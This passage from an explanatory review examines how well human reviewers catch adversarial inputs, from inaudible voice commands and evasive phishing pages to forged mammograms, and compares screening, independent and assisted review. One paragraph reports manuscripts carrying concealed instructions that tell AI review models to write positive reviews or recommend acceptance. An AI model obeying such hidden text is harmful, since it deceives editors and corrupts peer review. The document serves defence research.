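Readers can therefore easily recognize the intended word and notice that it is misspelled. But ordinary writers also make typing mistakes, so a reviewer who treated each one as a sign of tampering would raise many false alarms. Correcting the spelling before the classifier processes the text takes less work, and nobody has to guess why the mistake is there.

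### Speech that sounds like noise

Attackers can alter sound slightly or drastically. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues distorted a spoken command so badly that people heard noise, while a speech recogniser still transcribed the words. These clips are the audio equivalent of fooling images. When the researchers asked people to transcribe the most effective version, nobody recovered the command.

Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that transcription is too demanding a test because people often perceive more than they can report. They made new clips by the same method and had listeners choose between two options each time, the approach that had led to the dispute over fooling images. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments, and about three quarters passed the attention and sound checks.

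| Task | Correct | Beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick which of two clips contains speech | 70.6% | 41% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Pick the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| The same, with the options shown only after the clip | 67.8% | 36% |
| Pick the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

Guessing would score 50% on every task, and the last column corrects for it in the same crude way as for fooling images.

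The first two experiments tested whether listeners noticed speech in the clips. The clips without speech were the same recordings played backwards, so they matched the others in length, pitch and loudness. With single clips, listeners said "speech" for 63% of the forward recordings and 38.5% of the backward ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, a real but weak sensitivity. Backward speech is also a demanding comparison. Someone at home would be comparing the strange noise with silence or a passing car, and would probably notice it much more easily.

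The third and fourth experiments tested whether people understood any of the words. Someone who heard "It is no use crying over spilled" had to choose between, say, "milk" and "medicine". Catching one word, such as "crying", could be enough to choose correctly. The phrases were the 20 that listeners had found easiest to identify as speech in the second experiment, so 68% may overstate how well people would do with an arbitrary command. In the fourth experiment, people who played the clip only once, before seeing the options, still chose correctly 69.8% of the time, so they can't have relied on the options to know what to listen for.

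The fifth experiment used sums such as "six minus two", and Lepori and Firestone take it as evidence that people understood whole messages. They ruled out the possibility that people caught only the word "minus" and favoured the smaller answer, because people were right 67.8% of the time on problems where that strategy would mislead them. But someone who hears "six" and "two" and misses the word between them still knows that the answer is 4 or 8, which is usually enough to choose between 4 and a random wrong answer. The result shows that people heard much of the message, though not necessarily every word.

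For a phone's owner, the first two experiments matter most. Lepori and Firestone suggest that a person who merely suspects a hidden command could switch the device off without knowing what the command was. Acting on its content would be harder because real attacks don't come with two possible answers, so the finding that nobody could transcribe the clips is still more relevant there. The attacked recogniser, CMU Sphinx, is also an older design that works differently from the neural networks in newer recognisers.

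### Recordings with small changes

An attacker can also add a quiet sound to an ordinary recording, as with the altered panda, and people still hear the original. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners correctly identified 93.5% of unaltered spoken commands and 92.0% of altered ones, and nobody heard the command that the attacker had planted. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had 22 people transcribe original and altered sentences, and found no significant difference in their errors. A test this small could miss a modest difference, but the listeners did not start hearing the hidden text.

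*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes recordings with alterations designed to be hard to hear and to keep working when played aloud in a room. Listeners reported noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 6% of clean ones. That is a d′ of about 2.5, higher than in any of the single-picture tests with faint noise. When listeners had the clean recording for comparison, they picked it out 89% of the time. Listeners reported noise in every clip from an earlier version that didn't try to conceal the alterations. The researchers concede that even with concealment, recordings robust enough to work in a room are significantly easier to distinguish from clean sound.

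A person who hears noise in a recording still has to decide whether it is a sign of an attack, because bad microphones, poor phone lines and compressed files also produce noise. The experiment did not test recordings with these ordinary kinds of noise, so its false-alarm rate of 6% applies only to clean recordings.

Hearing the noise also seems to reveal little about what the machine will do. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested six altered clips on 25 people each. By the third playing, participants knew that each clip contained a hidden voice and had to pick the phrase from a list of eight. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. Lepori and Firestone recommend this kind of sensitive test, and it found no sign that people partly understood the phrases. People probably do better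 with distorted speech because it starts with a person or a speech program saying the command, and some of that survives, whereas a small change to a piece of music need not contain anything that resembles speech.

### Phishing pages that get past the detector

A phishing page imitates the website of a company such as PayPal to steal people's passwords. Detectors are designed to block these pages before anyone sees them, so a page altered to get past a detector is an adversarial input. As with face morphs, the attacker has to fool a machine and then a person. Here, recognition means judging that the page is fake, and noticing means spotting the change that fooled the detector.

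For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained real phishing pages from a security company whose detector compares each page with the websites of known brands. They showed screenshots to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages tricked most participants, including experts in information technology, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake.

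The researchers deliberately chose both crude and convincing pages, so the study can't show what proportion of evasive pages deceive people. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude. The company's detector blocks pages above one level of confidence, lets through those below another, and sends the rest to human analysts. All the pages in the study came from that middle group, so the detector had not been confidently wrong about any of them.

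Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, added the missing comparison with ordinary phishing pages. They built a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept the versions that the detector missed. They also used real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector.

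Two groups of 235 people each judged 15 screenshots of well-known brands. Both groups saw seven legitimate pages. The other eight were ordinary phishing pages for one group and evasive ones for the other.

| Page | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | 86% and 88% in the two groups |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Evasive phishing, all types | 62% |
| – with typing errors added | 85% |
| – with small images in the footer, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
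| – real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

A page that escaped the machine was therefore no more likely to deceive people than ordinary phishing, and in some cases less likely. But people were already missing half of the ordinary pages, and three of the four deliberate alterations made no significant difference to that. The detector's success is what changes. Suppose that it stops 98% of ordinary phishing pages and people believe 49% of the rest. Then

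0.02 × 0.49 ≈ 1%

of ordinary pages get past both. If an evasive page always gets past the detector and people believe it half the time, the figure is 50%. The person is exactly as good as before, but is now the only safeguard.

The higher score for real evasive pages is hard to interpret. Those pages covered only eight of the 15 brands and came from a different collection than the ordinary ones. They may have been cruder for reasons unrelated to the detector. Everyone in that group also saw a page with typing errors, which may have led them to look for mistakes on the other pages.

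Except on pages with typing errors, most people who recognised a phishing page seem to have done so without noticing the alteration that had fooled the detector. Yuan and colleagues asked participants what had influenced each judgement and analysed the answers that mentioned something specific. For pages with typing errors, 74% of these answers correctly called the page phishing and mentioned the errors. For the other alterations, the figures were 13% (footer images), 8% (visible password) and 4%. People who recognised those pages as phishing usually gave other reasons, such as an odd layout or a request for information that the company would not normally make, though some may have noticed the alteration without writing it down.

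People were slightly less accurate on pages for brands whose websites they said they visited at least sometimes. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence. One participant thought a fake Wells Fargo page was real because they had checked their real Wells Fargo account just before the study. Knowing about phishing raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but knowing about computer security made no measurable difference.

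#### Should participants know about the phishing?

The two teams, which share a member, disagree about what to tell participants. Draganovic and colleagues did not mention phishing because victims usually aren't expecting it. Yuan and colleagues say this can make answers unreliable. They told everyone what the study was about and treat their results as an upper limit on how well people would do in daily life. The warned group is a better model for a reviewer whose job is to check suspicious pages. The 62% figure is probably too high for an ordinary user.

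People sometimes catch phishing emails that automated security systems miss. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined messages that got past all the security systems at five companies over ten months. The study included only messages that recipients had recognised and reported, so it doesn't show how many others people failed to recognise, or recognised but simply deleted.

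The newest user study, in *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured only how similar fake login pages look to real ones. Fourteen language models built imitations of four well-known login pages, and 61 people compared the results with the real pages side by side. The average rating was 2.02 on a scale from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). However, a victim seldom has the real page open for comparison, and participants in the other two studies believed many fakes when they saw one page at a time. The study also did not measure whether anyone would have entered a password.

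### When the person and the machine receive different inputs

People have a chance of noticing all the attacks described so far because they can see or hear the altered material. Some other attacks rely on signals that only the machine can detect. Lepori and Firestone mention voice commands at ultrasonic frequencies, which a microphone can pick up but people cannot hear.

Text can also be altered in ways a reader can't see. A program receives text as a series of numerical codes, while a person sees the shapes those codes produce on the screen. Some codes have no visible shape, and some different codes look identical, so two messages can look the same to a reader but be different inputs to a classifier. A document file can also contain whole sentences that don't appear on screen or in print.

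Some scientists now use language models to help them review manuscripts before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts that contained concealed instructions to such models and sorts the instructions into four types. Most told the model to write only a positive review. Others told it to recommend accepting the paper, to do both, or to praise particular strengths, which they described in detail.

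Expertise cannot help a reader notice these instructions, because they do not appear in the printed manuscript. A reviewer who studies every line of it has no reason to expect the model to go wrong. With the altered panda, a sharper eye or a better monitor might at least reveal the change.

Scientists are partly protected from hidden text if they read the manuscript and form an opinion before seeing the model's review. But reviewers often disagree about a paper for honest reasons, so a favorable review from the model of a paper the scientist finds weak doesn't point to tampering as clearly as a classifier labeling an obvious panda a gibbon. A scientist who uses the model to avoid reading the whole paper has no independent opinion to compare with the model's review.

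Reviewers can spot hidden or altered text only if the display shows them what the model receives. Software can do this by revealing concealed passages and marking unusual characters. Anyone would then notice a sentence ordering the model to be enthusiastic, but they might still overlook a string of odd codes that changes a classifier's label, because they would have to know that it mattered.

The other approach is to restrict the machine to what people can perceive. The developers of the ultrasonic attack suggested that speech recognisers could ignore frequencies outside the range of human hearing. *Dompteur* (2021) applies a similar idea to quieter attacks, modifying a speech recogniser so that attackers have to make changes people can hear. The researchers confirmed this by having people rate altered recordings against the originals. For documents, a system could give the model a picture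 of the page instead of the underlying file, so that the model would not receive text that readers can't see. However, an attacker could then go back to altering pixels.

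## How many attacks would a human reviewer catch in practice?

None of the image experiments described so far had people review a long stream of inputs containing a few attacks. An estimate of how many attacks a reviewer would catch therefore has to account for how the review is organised and how rare attacks are, as well as the laboratory results.

In a third arrangement, screening, the reviewer looks only for signs of tampering and passes or flags each input without labeling it. Screening depends on noticing tampering, whereas independent and assisted review depend on recognizing what the input is.

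### Screening for tampering

Before training, Reader 4, the most accurate radiologist in the study of forged mammograms, flagged 71% of the fakes and 6% of the real images. Half of the images in that test were fake. If the same reader screened 10,000 images, of which 10 were fake, those rates would produce about 7 correct flags and 599 false ones. About 1.2% of the flagged images would be fake.

In general, if a share π of the images is fake, and the reader flags a share h of the fakes and a share f of the real images, then

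share of flags that are right = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

| Fakes in 10,000 images | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 599 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 71 | 594 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 710 | 540 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 3,550 | 300 | 92% |

The reader's skill is the same in every row. For half of the reader's flags to be correct, about 780 of the 10,000 images would have to be fake, which would be an extremely high rate of attack for a hospital.

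Only 1.2% of the flagged images are fake, but a flagged image is still about 12 times as likely to be fake as one picked at random. The flags could be useful if someone had a reliable way to check those 606 images, such as comparing each file with the scanner's original. But if that check were quick and automatic, like verifying a digital signature, the hospital could run it on all 10,000 images and would not need the reader to screen them.

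The 6% may also be too low for a workplace. In the session before the mixed test, Reader 4 called 40% of the images fake, though all of them were real. At that rate, the reader would raise about 4,000 false alarms in 10,000 images, and fewer than 0.2% of the flags would be right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing fakes in the mixed test helped readers learn what the real images looked like. A reviewer who sees one fake in a thousand images has little chance to learn this.

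Reader 3 caught only 35% of the fakes before training but wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the real images. With 10 fakes in 10,000 images, Reader 3 would catch three or four and raise at most about 50 false alarms, so at least 6% of the flags would be right. That workload is much more manageable than Reader 4's, but Reader 3 would miss about two thirds of the fakes.

### What rarity does to the reviewer

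Research on visual search gives good reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that people behave the same way however rare the fakes are. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Something similar seems to happen to professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period. Six of the 14 radiologists later read only those 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, so half of what they read showed cancer. The radiologists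 missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

The setting and the share of cancers both changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that poor motivation is an unlikely cause, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, which fits radiologists being more reluctant to flag a case, though the fall could be due to chance.

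*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though this may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, and attacks may be much rarer than that.

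Reader 4's results in the mixed test give a d′ of about 2.1. If the rarity of fakes made this reader cautious enough to flag only 1% of real images, the reader would catch about 41% of the fakes at the same d′, instead of 71%. In the example with 10 fakes, the reader would flag about 104 images, four of them fake. About 4% of the flags would then be correct, which is a higher share than before.

Rarity is less certain to make people cautious when they judge whether an image is genuine. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe sorting tasks in which people who got no feedback shifted the other way, counting more borderline items as members of a category as it became rarer. In a face-matching task, people were more likely to miss mismatches when these were rare, but only if they received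 feedback. A reviewer who screens for tampering seldom learns whether an image was genuine, and so might become too suspicious instead of too trusting. Reader 4's 40% false-alarm rate on a set with no fakes would fit that, though it came from a single session.

The effect of rarity is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes a test of seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that planting extra test cases among the mammograms did no better than having two people read each mammogram.

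Planted cases may be more useful for measurement. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use them to assess radiologists. A hospital could also plant forged scans to find out how many its staff notice during normal work.

### Independent review

A reviewer who labels an image before seeing the machine's answer can expose an attack without noticing that the image was altered. If the reviewer has written "panda" and the machine answers "gibbon", the disagreement reveals the problem. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch faint adversarial noise in scans in the same way, but they did not test this.

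Recognition experiments suggest that a reviewer would catch most attacks on everyday pictures. With unlimited time, people correctly labelled more than 86% of the cats and dogs that Veerabadran and colleagues altered with strong noise. They had only two labels to choose from, so any mistake would have matched the label the attacker wanted. With more labels, a reviewer who misreads a picture can still expose the attack by choosing a different wrong label from the machine's. People recognised only about 64% of the small photographs that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier. But only about 11% of the pictures led most raters to choose the classifier's wrong label, so independent reviewers might have disagreed with the classifier on nearly 90%.

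When the reviewer and the classifier disagree, someone still has to decide which is right, and it may not be the reviewer. In ordinary use, most disagreements won't come from attacks. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of clean images and the reviewer labels everything correctly. In 10,000 images with 10 successful attacks, there will be about 510 disagreements, and only about 2% of them will come from attacks. The figure for screening is about as low, but it does more harm there because a false alarm reveals nothing, while each of the other 500 disagreements here reveals an ordinary mistake that somebody would want to correct anyway.

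Comparing a human reviewer's answers with the machine's does little to catch content forgeries, because both make the same mistake. In the first trial by Mirsky and colleagues, comparing the radiologists' diagnoses with the screening model's would have exposed about 1% of the inserted tumours.

Removed tumours fooled both slightly less often. The radiologists found the cancer in 9 of 90 readings, and the model found it in 4 of 30 scans. If their successes were unrelated, the chance that exactly one of them would find a given cancer is

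0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 0.2

so about a fifth of the removals would have produced a disagreement. If the same few clumsy removals gave themselves away to both, there would be fewer disagreements, but both would then report the cancer.

Independent review also takes a lot of time. At 6 seconds per picture, roughly what participants in the SCOOTER studies took to rate an altered photograph, 10,000 pictures take about 17 hours. At 10 minutes per CT scan, 10,000 scans take about 1,700 hours. Many hospitals have a specialist read every scan, so they already spend most of that time and would only need to withhold the machine's answer until the specialist has recorded a diagnosis.

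### Assisted review

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested assisted review on natural and adversarial images in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. Participants saw an image, the label the network ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Before each decision, they read a short definition of the label and saw three sample photographs.

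The main study had 320 participants, recruited online. About half judged pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the rest judged only pictures of dogs, from 120 breeds. Each set contained equal numbers of ordinary photographs the network had labelled correctly, ordinary photographs it had labelled wrongly, and adversarial pictures with ε = 16.

In each half, one group saw only the label and confidence score, while the other groups also saw one kind of visual aid. Two of the aids were saliency maps made with GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation. A third was a map that marked the most prominent object without taking the classifier into account. The last aid was the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar to the picture by the network's measure.

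| Visual aid | All categories: correct labels accepted | Ordinary errors rejected | Adversarial errors rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Ordinary errors rejected | Adversarial errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 61% | 71% | 75% | 42% | 68% |
| GradCAM map | 89% | 59% | 70% | 78% | 39% | 65% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 87% | 60% | 75% | 79% | 32% | 59% |
| Map of the main object | 84% | 60% | 72% | 71% | 46% | 67% |
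| Three similar photographs | 89% | 63% | 75% | 80% | 33% | 58% |

The adversarial figures are estimates that assume a third of the trials used adversarial images. Accuracy on those images is then three times the overall accuracy minus twice the accuracy on ordinary photographs. For people who judged all categories without a visual aid, that gives 3 × 72.4 − 2 × 73.2 ≈ 71%. For those who saw three similar photographs, it gives 75.1%, and the paper reports 75.07%.

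People therefore accepted about 29% of the attacker's labels when they had no visual aid. Nguyen and colleagues note that the attack often produced a label close to the correct one. For example, it changed "bee-eater" to "lorikeet" and "collie" to "Shetland sheepdog". Someone who knows little about birds may accept "lorikeet" but would reject "school bus". An attacker who expects a human check has a reason to choose a plausible label, if one serves the purpose of the attack.

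The confidence score may also have influenced people. Among ordinary errors from all categories, people without a visual aid rejected 79% when the network's confidence was below 30%, but only 43% when it was at least 80%. Some of the confident errors may have been easier to defend, so the score may not explain the whole difference. The researchers divided the adversarial images equally between low, medium and high confidence, whereas a real attacker would try to make the classifier confident. Reviewers might therefore reject fewer than 71% of the labels produced by a real attack.

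None of the maps clearly improved people's decisions. The similar photographs helped with the full range of categories, where they could show, for example, that a lorikeet has different colouring from the bird in the picture. With dogs, they made people more likely to accept wrong labels, because they often showed a breed almost identical to the real one.

Expertise in machine learning made little difference, though only 11 researchers took part in that test. Knowing how a heat map works does not help a reviewer recognise a bird such as a bee-eater. Researchers shown GradCAM heat maps rejected 32 of 46 adversarial labels (70%), and those shown similar photographs rejected 47 of 64 (73%).

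Whether a reviewer improves the system seems to depend on how well they know the categories. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how people would do on ordinary photographs in their usual proportions, and compared them with a simple rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is high enough. Across all categories, the rule was right 81% of the time, people shown only the confidence score 85%, and the best group shown a map 89%. For dogs, the rule was also right 81% of the time, but people were right only about 76% of the time.

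Every participant saw the machine's label, so the study cannot show how much the label misled them. Someone who reads "lorikeet" first may look for a lorikeet. But the label and its sample photographs may also have helped people who could not have named the bird unaided. Testing this would require a second group to name the same pictures without the label.

### Where the laboratory misleads

Several features of these experiments make screening look easier than it would be in practice. Participants usually know that some inputs are altered, and often about half are. Dutta and Zhang's viewers also had a clean copy for comparison. Many studies exclude careless participants. For example, Nguyen and colleagues kept only people who answered all ten check questions correctly in the test with all categories.

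Other features of these studies make recognition look harder than it would be in practice. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture only briefly, and the CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny. The readers of the forged mammograms had no patient notes, and Zhou and colleagues expect that a patient's history would quickly alert a radiologist if someone had replaced the whole scan with a fake. The history might also expose a large tumour that wasn't there a month earlier, but it would be little help in spotting a small one in a patient with no earlier scans. Reviewers at work can also often ask a colleague or request another picture.

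The published detection rates are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday screening, while the recognition rates may be somewhat lower than they would achieve in careful independent review. Assisted review is harder to judge because two thirds of the labels in the study by Nguyen and colleagues were wrong. This gives people a good reason to reject labels they might accept from a machine that is nearly always right.

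### Automated detectors

Software can detect some attacks that people cannot see. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained detectors on clean and altered medical images. Against one standard attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.4% of the full range, the best detector was 100% accurate on CT scans and mammograms and 90% accurate on brain MRI scans. Accuracy fell for smaller changes. False alarms are also a problem for software when attacks are rare. If 10 in 10,000 images were attacks, and a detector caught all 10 but wrongly flagged one clean image in 1,000, only about half of the images it flagged would be attacks. That share is still far higher than Reader 4's 1.2%, though Reader 4 faced a different kind of attack. Joel and colleagues did not test forged tumours or attacks designed to evade both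 the detector and the classifier, and they note that adversarial noise is easier to detect in medical images than in other pictures.

### Which review catches which attack?

In the table below, "experiment" means people made the kind of judgement the arrangement needs on that kind of attack, though the arrangement itself may not have been tested in a workplace. "Inference" means the entry follows from other results or from how the attack works. The percentages are shares of attacks caught. They come from different tasks, so small differences between cells mean little.

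| Kind of attack | Screening for tampering | Independent review | Assisted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole picture | Experiment: 27–42%, with 2–7% false alarms | Experiment: over 86% for cats and dogs, even with strong noise | Experiment: about 71% for all categories, without a visual aid |
| Noise made with an adversarially trained model | Inference: similar to other noise of the same strength | Experiment: up to about 89% on small photographs | Inference: fewer, because the wrong label may fit what the person sees |
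| Patch | Experiment: 4% if well hidden, 94.5% for plain noise in a square, both with a clean copy alongside | Inference: nearly all, because the object stays visible | Inference: most, unless the wrong label is plausible |
| Recoloured or regenerated picture | Experiment: most look altered, but subtle ones also raise doubts about real photographs | Inference: most, if the object stays recognisable | Inference: most, unless the wrong label is plausible |
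| Forged medical scan | Experiment: 29–71% of forged mammograms before training | Experiment: about 1% of inserted tumours. Inference: about a fifth of removed ones | Inference: almost none, because the label fits the scan |
| Natural adversarial image | Inference: none, because nobody has altered it | Inference: most, because people usually recognise the object | Inference: about 61%, the figure for ordinary errors |
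| Replaced words | Experiment: 60%, with 21% false alarms | Experiment: 72%, though the classifier's new label is sometimes right | Inference: fewer than in independent review |
| Text hidden from the reader | Inference: none, unless software reveals it | Inference: only where the right answer is clear | Inference: few, especially if the person relies on the machine's reading |
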